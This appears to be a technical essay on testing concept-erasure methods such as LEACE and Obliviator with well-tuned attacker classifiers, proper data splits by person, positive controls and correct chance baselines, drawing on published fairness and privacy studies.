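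Ravfogel and colleagues used the same device for erasure. They started from a game in which an eraser chooses a projection and a linear attacker tries to recover the attribute. Both players use the vectors only through dot products, so replacing those products with a kernel moves the game into the extended space. Solving it exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, which is practical only for a few hundred examples, so they approximated the kernel. They then used a small neural network to translate the edited points back into ordinary vectors. This hid gender from attackers that used the eraser's kernel, but attackers with other kernels could recover it.

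A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen:

- Group 0 has half its points at −1 and half at 1.
- Group 1 has a quarter at −√2, half at 0 and a quarter at √2.

Both groups have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0. By the same theorem as before, an attacker that takes a weighted sum of h, h² and h³ therefore learns nothing. But the average of h⁴ is 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, and an attacker with access to the fourth power can separate the groups perfectly. An eraser that equalised only the averages of h, h² and h³ would pass a test with a cubic kernel and leave the attribute fully recoverable.

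The Gaussian kernel seems to avoid this, since it includes powers of every order. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use that property in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two groups' mean vectors in the extended space. With a Gaussian kernel, the population MMD is zero only if the groups have identical distributions.

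In practice, one can only make an estimate of the MMD small, and what counts as small depends on the kernel's width σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²). For the two groups in the list above, the squared MMD is 0.68 with σ = 0.3, 0.036 with σ = 1, and about 0.00002 with σ = 3. The groups share no points, yet with the widest kernel, sampling noise would hide their difference in any sample of ordinary size.

Saillenfest and Lemberger also warn that matching distributions this way does not explicitly align the ordinary means, so some linear leakage may remain. One version of their method therefore applies LEACE first. For the same reason, the pool of attackers should include a logistic regression even when the eraser was designed to stop nonlinear ones.

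### Ten attackers against six erasers

Akbari and colleagues provide the most informative recent example of an attacker pool. They introduced an eraser called Obliviator and compared it with five earlier methods. Obliviator alternates between two steps. First it trains a small network to reduce a kernel measure of dependence between the vectors and z. Then it re-expresses the vectors through functions that make the useful content easier to find, without increasing their alignment with z. After each round, a set of attackers measures how much of z is left.

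Earlier evaluations had often relied on the default MLP of a standard software library. Akbari and colleagues trained ten attackers on each representation and reported the highest accuracy:

- three runs of an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units, each with a different random seed;
- seven SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, with (γ, C) set to (10, 5), (10, 10), (5, 10), (5, 5), (1, 5), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1).

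C sets how heavily the SVM penalises errors on its training examples. Taking the highest of ten scores inflates the result slightly through luck, but far too little to explain the gaps below.

They tested on three datasets. DIAL-Mention and DIAL-Sentiment contain tweets labelled with dialect, as a proxy for race, and Bias in Bios contains biographies labelled with gender. The last two columns show how far above chance the attackers still scored against the best of the five earlier methods.

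| Dataset | Share of the larger group (chance) | Fine-tuned BERT | Frozen BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | 50% | 12 points | 12 points |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 63% | 13 points | 9 points |
| Bias in Bios | 54% | 14 points | 8 points |

On DIAL-Mention, the best earlier eraser left race predictable with about 62% accuracy. The difference between the two columns can't be attributed to fine-tuning (further training of BERT on the task) alone, because Obliviator also had access to the task labels during erasure in the fine-tuned comparison but not in the frozen one.

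The attackers' accuracy against Obliviator fell to chance in all six settings. Akbari and colleagues were testing their own method, which matters more for this result than for the leakage they found in earlier methods. Successful attacks showed that leakage, and they count whoever carries them out. The only doubt is whether the earlier methods were run with good settings. The claim that Obliviator removes everything rests only on failed attacks. The researchers also kept erasing until the attackers' accuracy came close to chance, so a score near chance from those attackers is partly a result of the stopping rule.

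They did try attackers from outside the pool. On Bias in Bios, neither an MLP with five hidden layers nor random forests of 100 trees recovered more than the original ten. This result supports their conclusion of "full concept erasure", but the conclusion is still stronger than the evidence. They acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee is still an open problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, which claims a better trade-off than Obliviator, says nonlinear erasers in general leave it uncertain whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover. Its own guarantee applies to representations that meet ideal conditions, which its training procedure may not reach.

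Obliviator's running times show how much an evaluation can depend on the attacker. For gender in frozen BERT vectors, without task labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to bring the attackers' accuracy from 99.4% down to 70%, but 324 seconds, about two-thirds of the total, to bring it from 60% to chance. With a weaker attacker whose accuracy fell to chance early, the evaluation would have reported the same success without the slowest part of the erasure.

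### When the neural networks failed and the SVM did not

In the paper's appendix, Akbari and colleagues tried erasing in a single step, with a larger encoder of four hidden layers. Their MLP attackers scored at chance on the resulting representations, but the SVM with γ = 10 and C = 10 scored around 80%.

They then used Obliviator's second step to reduce the dimension of these vectors and trained the MLPs again. This time the MLPs did about as well as the SVM. Reducing the dimension can't have added information about z to the individual vectors, since the shorter vectors are a function of the longer ones. The MLPs had therefore failed to learn information that was already available to them. Akbari and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to training difficulty. If the pool had consisted of MLPs only, the attribute would have appeared to be gone on all three seeds.

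The attack succeeded at γ = 10, which gives a narrow kernel and a very flexible decision boundary. Akbari and colleagues call this a large kernel scale with a coarse boundary, but elsewhere they define γ as 1/(2σ²), so a larger γ means a narrower kernel. The similarity of two points falls to one half at a distance of 0.26 when γ = 10, and at 1.18 when γ = 0.5. A narrow kernel lets the SVM draw small regions around individual training points, which it needs to do if the encoder has mixed the two groups together without making them overlap. Such mixing can be undone, so it doesn't count as removing the attribute.

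The finding also suggests that attacks should include dimensionality reduction. An attacker may apply any transformation to h before predicting z, and results on the transformed vectors are valid for the original ones. If the transformation uses z, it must be fitted without the examples used for the final score.

Akbari and colleagues propose training accuracy as an additional check. They argue that if a flexible network can't fit its training examples, the groups probably overlap. In their runs, the training accuracy of the five-layer MLP fell close to chance as erasure progressed. But stalled training can also produce low training accuracy, so the check is useful only if the same network can fit other vectors of the same size and scale.

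### Tuning the attackers

Scaling comes first because erasers can shrink a signal without removing it. Suppose an eraser multiplies the one coordinate that reveals z by 0.01. All the information is still there, but a linear attacker needs a weight 100 times larger to use it. The usual penalty on squared weights makes the penalty for that weight 10,000 times larger, so the trained attacker will probably make almost no use of the coordinate. Standardising each coordinate reverses the shrinkage. If the shrunken direction combines several coordinates, the attacker needs whitening, which rotates the vectors to their principal components and rescales each one. Whitening also amplifies directions that contain only noise, so it makes sense to try both standardising and whitening, and to drop directions whose variance is no larger than rounding error.

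The right γ for a Gaussian kernel depends on the scale of the vectors. Two standardised vectors of 768 numbers have an average squared distance of 1,536. With γ = 10, every pair then has a similarity of practically zero, and the SVM gives the same answer for every new point. Its accuracy would be at chance even if the attribute were still recoverable. It is common to start by setting σ to the median distance between examples, as Akbari and colleagues did for the kernels in their eraser. An attacker should then try the corresponding γ and several larger and smaller values, since the attack may need a narrower kernel.

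The search over regularisation strength needs to cover several powers of ten, including values close to zero. Strong regularisation helps with weak signals spread over many coordinates, while complicated boundaries need weaker regularisation. For an SVM, C and γ need to vary together, because a narrow kernel behaves quite differently with a small C than with a large one.

For MLPs, the learning rate usually matters more than another hidden layer. Three or four values between 0.0001 and 0.01 are a reasonable start, with at least three seeds for the best of them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) halves the learning rate of its standard classifiers after every epoch without a new lowest loss on the development set, and stops training after four such epochs in a row. This gives a slow attacker several chances to improve before training ends.

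Each removal method in a comparison should get its own search over attacker settings, because settings that suit the unedited vectors can be badly wrong after an eraser has changed the vectors' dimension and scale.

### How much data the attacker needs

A well-tuned attacker can also fail because it has too few examples. For a simple case, take a balanced attribute and vectors of d numbers with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The two group means lie at a distance m on either side of their midpoint. An attacker that knows the direction between them has an accuracy of Φ(m), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If it must estimate the direction from n examples, its accuracy is approximately

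Φ( m / √(1 + d / (n·m²)) ).

With d = 768, the length of a BERT vector, and m chosen so that the best possible accuracy is 60%, this gives:

| Training examples | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.8% |
| 10,000 | 56.8% |
| 100,000 | 59.5% |
| Unlimited | 60.0% |

This is the easiest kind of signal to detect, a difference in means with no complicated boundary. Even so, with 1,000 examples the attacker achieves less than a third of the possible margin over chance, and someone with a small test set could easily mistake 52.8% for noise.

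It is therefore worth training the strongest attackers on, say, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples and plotting their scores on the same test set. If the curve has levelled off, more data of the same kind would probably not help that attacker. If it is still rising at the largest training size, the last score understates the leakage, because a real attacker with more data would do better. If the curve stays flat at chance, the attribute may be gone, or the attacker may need far more examples before it learns anything.

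### Positive controls

Positive controls, runs on vectors known to contain the target, help distinguish these explanations. They need the same tuning procedure and number of examples as the test.

The obvious first control is to run the attacker on the unedited vectors. If it can't predict z from them, there is a bug, a scaling problem or too little data, and its failure after erasure is meaningless. This control is easy to pass, though. In the Bias in Bios experiments, the attackers started at 99.4% accuracy on the unedited vectors, and an attacker that finds a signal that strong may still miss one that allows only 55% accuracy.

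You can test what an attacker would miss by planting a weak signal in the erased vectors. You pick a random unit vector u and flip a fair coin for each example, adding 0.126·u to the example's vector on heads and subtracting it on tails. You then train the attacker to predict the coin flips. Because the flips are random, any leakage already in the vectors doesn't help. If the vectors have unit Gaussian noise in every direction, the best possible accuracy is 55%. By the formula above, a linear attacker on 768-number vectors with 10,000 training examples would score only about 52%. If an attacker can't detect the planted signal, its failure to predict the real attribute doesn't rule out leakage of that size.

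A second planted signal can test nonlinear attackers. It uses two unrelated coordinates that are symmetric around zero. In a random fifth of the examples, the evaluator flips the sign of the second coordinate where necessary, so that the two signs agree for heads and disagree for tails. The means for heads and tails stay equal, so a logistic regression performs at chance, while an attacker that learns to multiply the two coordinates reaches 60% accuracy.

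Neither planted signal shows whether the eraser has made the remaining traces of the attribute hard to learn, as seems to have happened with the single-step encoder. One way to test this is to run the eraser again with the values of z shuffled among the examples, which will distort the vectors in a similar way without targeting the true attribute. If the attacker can't recover the true attribute from these vectors either, the distortion may be causing it to fail. *LEACE* uses a related control when measuring how erasure affects language models. It removes a random subspace of the same dimension, to separate the effect of losing the concept from the effect of losing any subspace of that size.

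### Does a powerful attacker learn the attribute by itself?

People who use classifiers, usually called probes, to study what neural networks represent often prefer weak ones. They worry that a powerful probe may learn the task itself, so that its accuracy reveals little about the representation. If this concern applied to removal tests, it would undermine the advice to search for the strongest attacker.

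The objection goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which compared a probe's accuracy on a real task, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, with its accuracy on a made-up control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes building the control task by giving every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabelling the whole corpus so that each word has its assigned label wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

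Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLPs at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a guard against probes whose accuracy reflects their own capacity.

Others have questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most frequent tag for words it hasn't seen. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real part-of-speech tags. That gap, its selectivity, would have made it the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the representation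 can't encode random labels. In a sense it can, because the vector identifies the word and the word determines the label.

The objection mostly fails for removal. An attacker receives only h, and if h is independent of z, even one with ten million parameters can't predict z for new people better than chance. A powerful attacker can memorise its training examples, but that doesn't help it predict z for anyone else. If it does beat chance on new people, it has learned a rule that connects h to z, and leakage means that such a rule exists. Choosing attackers by their selectivity would be harmful here because it favours linear ones, which LEACE is built to defeat.

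The objection is stronger against claims that a network uses the attribute, because information can be present in a vector without affecting what the network does. In BERT, linear probes find parts of speech most easily in the earlier layers. But when this information was erased one layer at a time in the *LEACE* experiments, accuracy in predicting words fell most at layer 11. A layer's attack accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the network relies on the information there.

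Controls are also useful when something other than the intended property could explain a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state, copied from a model's written reasoning, will lead to a correct direct answer. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

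If the same person contributes examples to both the training and test data, a powerful attacker may identify the person and output a memorised attribute, without having learned any rule that works for strangers. A control task can detect this by assigning each person a random label, training the attacker to predict it, and measuring its accuracy on the test examples. If the accuracy is clearly above chance, the training and test data share people or near-duplicates, and some of the apparent leakage may come from memorisation.

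## Keep the attacker's test data separate

A removal test uses labelled examples to fit the removal method, train the attackers, select the strongest attacker, and score it. Fitting includes every choice that shapes the removal, such as the value of λ or when to stop erasing. If two of these steps share examples, or use examples from the same people, the reported leakage can differ from what a real attacker would find on new people.

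| Two uses that share data | Reported leakage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting removal and training attackers | Too low | The attacker learns from vectors that the removal method cleaned more thoroughly than those of new people. |
| Fitting removal and selecting an attacker | Usually too low | The attacker that does best on the cleaned vectors may not be the one that does best on new people. |
| Fitting removal and final testing | Too low | The method removes the signal best on the examples used to fit it. |
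| Training and selecting attackers | Too low | Selection favours attackers that memorise, and these may do worse on the test data than others in the pool. |
| Training attackers and final testing | Too high | The attacker gets credit for labels it has memorised. |
| Selecting an attacker and final testing | Too high | The highest of several scores is partly luck. |

Four of the six overlaps make removal look better than it is. The overlap in the first row probably explains why Elazar and Goldberg's attacker scored 59.7% on tweets that adversarial training had not used, but 56.0% on tweets that it had.

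The effect in the last row is usually small, but it grows with the number of attackers. On 1,000 balanced test examples, the accuracy of an attacker that does no better than chance has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If ten such attackers make independent errors, the best will score 52.4% on average. Conversely, someone who trains ten equally leaky encoders and keeps the one with the lowest test-set attack score will understate its leakage by about the same amount.

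He and colleagues keep all four uses apart. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the people for testing and divide the rest into a large part A and a small part B. They train the eraser on A and the attackers on most of B, then compare the attackers on the rest of B. For their face photographs, they also separate exploring the data from testing hypotheses on it. They do all their exploratory work on 2,035 people and leave the other 8,142 untouched until the main experiment.

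### Why a linear probe cannot fail LEACE on its own data

LEACE makes the means of the two groups exactly equal on the examples used to fit it, so a logistic regression trained on those examples gets zero weights and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This would happen even if LEACE worked badly on other people.

Testing the same probe on new people again gives 0.5, even if their vectors differ by group, because a probe with zero weights gives everyone the same score. The attacker has to be trained on examples that weren't used to fit the eraser.

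New people's vectors usually differ a little between groups, because LEACE can only estimate the difference between the group means. He and colleagues estimate how much of this difference remains. For vectors of d numbers, rescaled to vary equally in all directions within each group, let n be the number of examples used for fitting and q the share of them with z = 1.

1. The true difference between the group means is δ. The sample gives δ + ξ, where ξ is sampling error with a variance of about 1/(n·q·(1 − q)) in each coordinate.
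2. LEACE deletes the direction of δ + ξ. Since δ equals (δ + ξ) − ξ, the only part of δ that survives is the part of −ξ perpendicular to the deleted direction.
3. That part has d − 1 coordinates, so its squared length is about (d − 1)/(n·q·(1 − q)).

If the original signal was large compared with the sampling error, its strength no longer matters. For Gaussian groups, a linear attacker that knew the remaining direction would have an AUROC of

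Φ( √( (d − 1) / (2·n·q·(1 − q)) ) ).

With d = 768 and a balanced attribute, this is 0.65 for an eraser fitted on 10,000 examples and 0.55 for one fitted on 100,000. If only a tenth of the 10,000 examples have z = 1, it rises to 0.74. These figures are rough upper limits because a real attacker must estimate the remaining direction from its own data.

In tests on face photographs, covering 85 task-attribute pairs and four encoders, a linear probe trained and scored on LEACE's fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. Linear attackers trained and tested on people outside that data averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, while MLP attackers averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Sampling error in the eraser can explain the small linear leak, but most of what remained was nonlinear information that LEACE isn't designed to remove.

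Fitting the eraser on all the labelled data before splitting it can even push scores below chance. Suppose each group is the same size in both halves of the data, and the eraser has made the group means equal over the full dataset. If the z = 1 vectors average 0.2 higher than the z = 0 vectors on some coordinate in the training half, they must average 0.2 lower in the test half. A linear attacker trained on the first half is then wrong more often than right on the second. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports a related problem in simulations and brain data, where regressing out a confounding variable gave below-chance accuracy. Refitting the regression in every fold of the cross-validation returned accuracy to plausible values.

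Someone who will release only a fixed file might still want to fit LEACE on that file, so that the guarantee covers it. But exact equality of the means creates a weakness of its own. It requires that

Σ zᵢ · (hᵢ − h̄) = 0,

where h̄ is the average vector. For vectors of 768 numbers, this gives up to 767 independent equations in the labels. An attacker who knows z for everyone in the file except a few hundred people could, in principle, solve for the missing labels. Fitting the eraser on people outside the release avoids this but leaves the small linear leak described above.

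An appendix to *LEACE* derives an "oracle" version of the method that, unlike the ordinary one, uses each vector's own label z to calculate how much to change that vector. Testing this version requires using the test labels during removal, so the test can't show how well the method would protect people whose attribute the data owner doesn't know.

### Attackers that recognise people

Splitting examples at random doesn't separate the four uses if each person contributes several examples. Suppose eight people contribute two tweets each, and each person's two vectors are close together because that person reuses the same words. If the evaluator puts one tweet from each person in the training set and the other in the test set, an attacker that copies the label of the nearest training vector will find the same person's other tweet every time and score 100%.

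The attacker would also score 100% if the labels were coin flips, one per person. If the evaluator instead trains it on six people and tests it on the other two, the nearest training vector belongs to a different person, and the attacker averages 50% on coin-flip labels.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) applies the random-label control described earlier to real data, by repeatedly shuffling the diagnoses among people. With smartphone voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom reported having Parkinson's disease, the shuffled diagnoses gave AUROCs centred on 0.95. The real diagnoses gave no higher an AUROC, so the classifier had learned little except who was speaking. With more people, the AUROCs for shuffled diagnoses fell because there were more voices to tell apart.

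The same problem can affect simple attackers. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, used logistic regression to predict depression from two-second segments of brain recordings from 63 people. The AUROC was 0.9996 when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.939 when the data were split by person. They also trained a classifier only to recognise the people and then looked up each recognised person's diagnosis, which gave an AUROC of 1.000. The inflated score also looked more reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 over ten repeats, compared with 0.045 for the split by person.

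Splitting by date doesn't solve the problem. In another of their datasets, a classifier trained on one day's recordings of 15 people recognised them 199 days later with 75% balanced accuracy, where chance was 6.7%.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* disputes splitting by person as the default, arguing that the theory of cross-validation assumes a split that is independent of the data and that a split by identity breaks this assumption. But the same theory assumes that the examples are independent of one another, and fifty tweets from one author are not. A random split instead measures how well the attacker does on new examples from people it has already seen. For most attributes, an attacker gains nothing from predicting the labels of those people, because it already has them. It may still link an anonymous vector to a known person, which is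 a privacy problem but a different one from leakage of z.

Splitting by person can understate the leakage when there are few people, because the attacker's training data may not be varied enough for it to learn a rule that works for new people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in their data and recommend recruiting more people. Collecting more examples from the same people would help less.

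Examples from the same recognisable source, such as one author, patient, speaker or photographed person, should all go in either the attacker's training data or its test data. Copies and near-copies, such as retweets, should also be kept together. If the attribute is speaker identity itself, the attacker has to train on every speaker it will be tested on, so the evaluator should split by recording session instead.

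### The 2019 replication

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, asked whether the 2018 results on gender and age would hold for other people's writing. Those results came from the mention-detection network and PAN16, a collection of up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Elazar was an author of both the 2018 and 2019 papers.

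Barrett and colleagues reran the original code but held out 10,000 test tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data. They also scored the same attackers on six other sets of text. All seven test sets were balanced by attribute. The encoders and attackers had all trained on PAN16. "Plain" below means the network trained without an adversary.

| Test examples | Age, plain | Age, adversarial | Gender, plain | Gender, adversarial |
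|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, other authors | 67.86% | 53.45% | 56.79% | 53.74% |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | – | – | 50.92% | 52.57% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.63% | 50.74% |
| Blogs | 50.63% | 55.12% | 50.85% | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03% | 50.26% | 50.44% | 49.28% |
| Other social media | 50.32% | 50.16% | 50.34% | 48.34% |
| PAN16, shuffled labels | 50.13% | 50.32% | 49.50% | 50.00% |

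They distinguish three kinds of correlation: those that hold in most contexts, those that hold only in a particular domain, and those that are accidents of a finite dataset. They favour the third explanation for the PAN16 leakage, concluding that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one sample of tweets, which would not bias the model's decisions on new samples.

To support this, they asked 28 people to guess the writer's gender for ten of the tweets that the attackers had classified correctly with the most confidence. The average guess was close to neutral and did not differ significantly between male and female writers. This suggests the tweets contained no obvious clues, but an attacker can combine many clues that are too weak for a reader to notice.

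The first row of the table fits Barrett and colleagues' conclusion least well. The attackers still score above chance after adversarial training, by a margin the paper reports as significant, and memorised authors can't explain this because no author appears in both the training and test data. Ten attackers trained on random halves of the training data averaged 55.3% for age on the same test tweets. However, at PAN16's average of about 390 tweets per user, the 10,000 test tweets come from only about 26 authors. If the attacker's accuracy varies between authors with a standard deviation of, say, 15 points, the average over 26 authors has a standard error of about 3 points, and a score of 53% or 54% could be luck.

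The number of people matters just as much for the 100 new authors, who wrote 49,600 tweets. If the tweets were independent, a score of 52.57% would be 11 standard errors above chance, but with only 100 authors the evidence is much weaker. Barrett and colleagues do not mark this score as significant, yet they do mark 50.63% on 8,000 blog sentences, so their markings are hard to explain by the number of examples alone. The blogs also produced the clearest exception to their conclusion, because age was more predictable after adversarial training, at 55.12%, than without it.

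The test with shuffled labels adds little evidence. No attacker can predict labels randomly reassigned after training, so scores were certain to be near 50%. Training new attackers on labels shuffled at the author level would have been a more useful control.

Attackers on the plain network also fell to about 50% on other text, although nobody had tried to remove anything from its representations. The failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence of how well removal worked. Barrett and colleagues write that their results leave open whether the data are biased and whether other models trained on them would be. They also call the results separate from the main finding of 2018, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute. They did not retest the race experiments.

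### Transfer and retraining

The dispute mixes two questions: whether an attacker trained on one sample still works on a new sample, and whether a new attacker could succeed if it trained on that new sample. The replication tested only the first.

The answers can differ completely. Barrett and colleagues give the example of the word "bling", which might be typical of one age group in reviews of accessories and of another in reviews of films. An attacker trained on the accessory reviews would do badly on the film reviews, perhaps worse than chance. An attacker trained on some of the film reviewers could use the same word to predict the age of the others.

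Their 100 new authors would be enough for a first test. An evaluator could train attackers on vectors from both networks for 70 of them and test the attackers on the other 30. If the new attackers beat chance where the PAN16 attackers failed, the attribute leaks in a form that varies between samples. If both sets of attackers fail, the new sample may be too small, which the evaluator can check by using the plain network as a positive control.

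Which question matters depends on the reason for removing the attribute:

- **Privacy.** Retraining matters whenever an attacker can learn z for some people in the release, like the participating hospital that He and colleagues consider. Transfer matters for attackers who have labels only from elsewhere. A failed transfer doesn't protect a release against someone with local labels.
- **Fairness.** For a classifier already in use, the evaluator should compare its decisions between groups on the people it will be applied to. An attacker from another sample can fail while that classifier still treats the groups differently. For classifiers that others may build later, the relevant attacker is one retrained on the new population.
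- **Claims about a model's internals.** Someone who claims that a network represents gender in one consistent way needs transfer. Success after retraining shows only that each sample contains some usable signal, which may differ from one sample to the next.

Neuroscientists face the last problem when they decode what a person sees from brain scans. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* trains a classifier on scans from one task, tests it on scans from another, and divides this cross-task accuracy by the within-task accuracy. Reporting both accuracies distinguishes a weak signal from one that changes form between tasks.

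Even successful transfer can be misleading. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* reports training a decoder to tell where a striped pattern appeared while its stripes had one orientation, then testing it with other orientations. The decoder can pass this test even when the brain area doesn't represent position independently of orientation, although people usually take success as evidence that it does. Likewise, an attacker needs only enough overlap between two samples to beat chance in both.

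### A split for 20,000 examples from 400 people

Suppose each of 400 people contributes about 50 labelled examples. The following split assigns whole people to each use:

| Use | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting and tuning the removal method | 160 | 8,000 |
| Training attackers | 140 | 7,000 |
| Selecting the strongest attacker | 40 | 2,000 |
| Final test | 60 | 3,000 |

The evaluator first fits the removal method on its 160 people and freezes it. The evaluator can then run four rounds, each with a different 60 of the other 240 people in the final test, so that each of them is tested once. In each round, the groups of 140 and 40 come from the remaining 180. Selection has to start again every round, because someone whose data helped choose an attacker in one round may be a test subject in the next.

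A useful extra check is to train the same attackers on the 160 people used to fit the removal method and score them on the same test people. If they do much worse than the main attackers, the method has probably removed the attribute more thoroughly from its own fitting data than from other people's data. These attackers have a larger training set, which would, if anything, make the gap smaller.

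If the encoder was already trained and edited on data from other people, the first row is unnecessary, and the evaluator can use its 160 people to train attackers. If the data owner plans to fit the final eraser on all 400 people, the test measures the erasure method rather than that particular eraser. In that case, the evaluator should refit the eraser in every round, leaving out the people whose data are used to train, select or test the attackers.

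People with each value of z should appear in every row, in similar proportions. Even then, a rare attribute may leave too few people to test on. If only 20 of the 400 people have z = 1, a final test of 60 people contains three of them, and even four rounds cover only 12. More examples from those 12 would not make up for the small number of people.

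## Set the right baseline for chance

An attacker's score counts as leakage only to the extent that it exceeds what someone could score without the representation. For a balanced binary attribute unrelated to the task, that baseline is 50%. Real data usually don't meet these conditions, because one value of the attribute is more common than the other and the task label is associated with the attribute.

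### When one value is more common

In DIAL-Sentiment, one of the tweet datasets on which Akbari and colleagues tested erasers, 63% of the examples share one value of the attribute. Always guessing that value gives 63% accuracy, so the chance baseline is 63%, the majority-class rate. This rate should come from the same test examples as the attacker's accuracy, because the proportions of attribute values can differ between splits, especially when all of a person's examples go into the same split.

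Accuracy remains hard to read even next to the right majority rate. Here are four made-up attackers on data with a 63/37 split:

| Attacker | Right on the larger group | Right on the smaller group | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 100% | 0% | 63.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| A | 90% | 30% | 67.8% | 60.0% | 0.20 |
| B | 60% | 75% | 65.6% | 67.5% | 0.35 |
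| C | 40% | 80% | 54.8% | 60.0% | 0.20 |

Attacker A is more accurate than B but separates the groups less well. Attacker C separates them as well as A does, even though its accuracy is eight points below the majority rate. So accuracy above the majority rate shows leakage, but a representation can still leak the attribute when accuracy is below that rate.

The rescaled form in the last column is the inference advantage from the opening section. For an attribute with K values, chance for balanced accuracy is 1/K, and the rescaled form is (K × balanced accuracy − 1)/(K − 1). Rescaled numbers are easy to misread. For example, Pont and Garth compare erasers whose "adjusted balanced" leakage is below 10%. If this is the usual rescaling, as the name suggests, their limit for a binary attribute is a balanced accuracy of 55%, not 60%.

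For an attacker that outputs only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. The two differ for attackers that output graded scores, where AUROC avoids a common problem with balanced accuracy. If only 5% of the examples have z = 1, an attacker trained with ordinary cross-entropy may never give anyone a probability above one half of having z = 1. It then predicts 0 for everyone, so its balanced accuracy is 50% even if its scores rank people well. Using either AUROC or a training loss that weights the groups equally will reveal what the attacker has learned.

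### What the task label gives away

Suppose that 80% of the people with y = 1 have the attribute (z = 1), and 20% of the people with y = 0 do. Guessing z = y from the task label alone is then right 80% of the time, and if the two task classes are equally large, its AUROC is also 0.80. An attacker that gets an AUROC of 0.78 from h is well above 0.5 but still does slightly worse than this guess.

The general formula uses the association between label and attribute,

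β = P(y = 1 | z = 1) − P(y = 1 | z = 0).

If we use y itself as the score, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, which is the average of P(y = 1 | z = 1) and P(y = 0 | z = 0). That average is ½ + β/2. When β is negative, scoring by 1 − y turns the ranking round, so

**label-only AUROC = ½ + |β|/2.**

He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. The name comes from the distinction in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) between inferring a sensitive value from a model and filling it in from known correlations.

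β conditions on the attribute, not on the label, and it is easy to get this backwards. With equally large task classes, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 either way. But suppose only 10% of people have y = 1. Then 26% of everyone has the attribute, β falls to 0.28, and the label-only AUROC is 0.64. The label-only accuracy is still 80%, but the majority rate has risen to 74%.

Accuracy can also hide how well the label predicts the removed attribute. In the chest radiographs that He and colleagues use, 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung show a chest tube (39%), compared with 170 of the other 16,041 (1%). "No tube" is the best guess for both diagnoses, so knowing the diagnosis does not raise accuracy above the majority rate of 92.6%. Yet β is 0.77, and predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. The label-only baseline therefore has to use the same score as the attack.

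A task with more than two labels requires building the label-only attacker from data. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) count how often each value of the attribute occurs with each task label in the attacker's data, then guess the most common value for each label. The same frequencies can serve as scores for computing an AUROC.

### Dataset leakage

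Counting stops working when images carry many labels, because most combinations occur only a few times. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained neural networks as attackers to predict the gender of people in photographs from labels alone. The labels described the objects in the picture (the COCO dataset) or the action taking place (imSitu). They trained and tested the attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so chance was 50%. Given human-annotated labels, the attackers were right 67.72% of the time on COCO and 68.26% on imSitu. Wang and colleagues call this dataset leakage.

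They then gave attackers the outputs of a network trained to predict those labels, and the attackers predicted gender with 70.46% accuracy on COCO and 76.93% on imSitu. Comparing these figures with the accuracy from the true labels would understate the extra leakage, putting it at less than three points on COCO. The network makes many mistakes, and if these were random, its outputs should be a worse guide to gender than the true labels. So Wang and colleagues randomly flipped true labels until they matched the network's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. Against this baseline, the extra leakage was 9.93 points on COCO and 20.47 on imSitu.

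I would not put full weight on those margins.

The attackers on the network received its unrounded scores for every label, while the attackers on the flipped labels received only a yes or no for each one. Unrounded scores carry more information, so this difference in format may explain some of the gap.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the networks on data in which each label occurred about equally often with men and women:

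| Data | Attack on true labels | Attack on labels with matched F1 | Attack on network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72% | 60.53% | 70.46% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15% | 52.85% | 63.22% |
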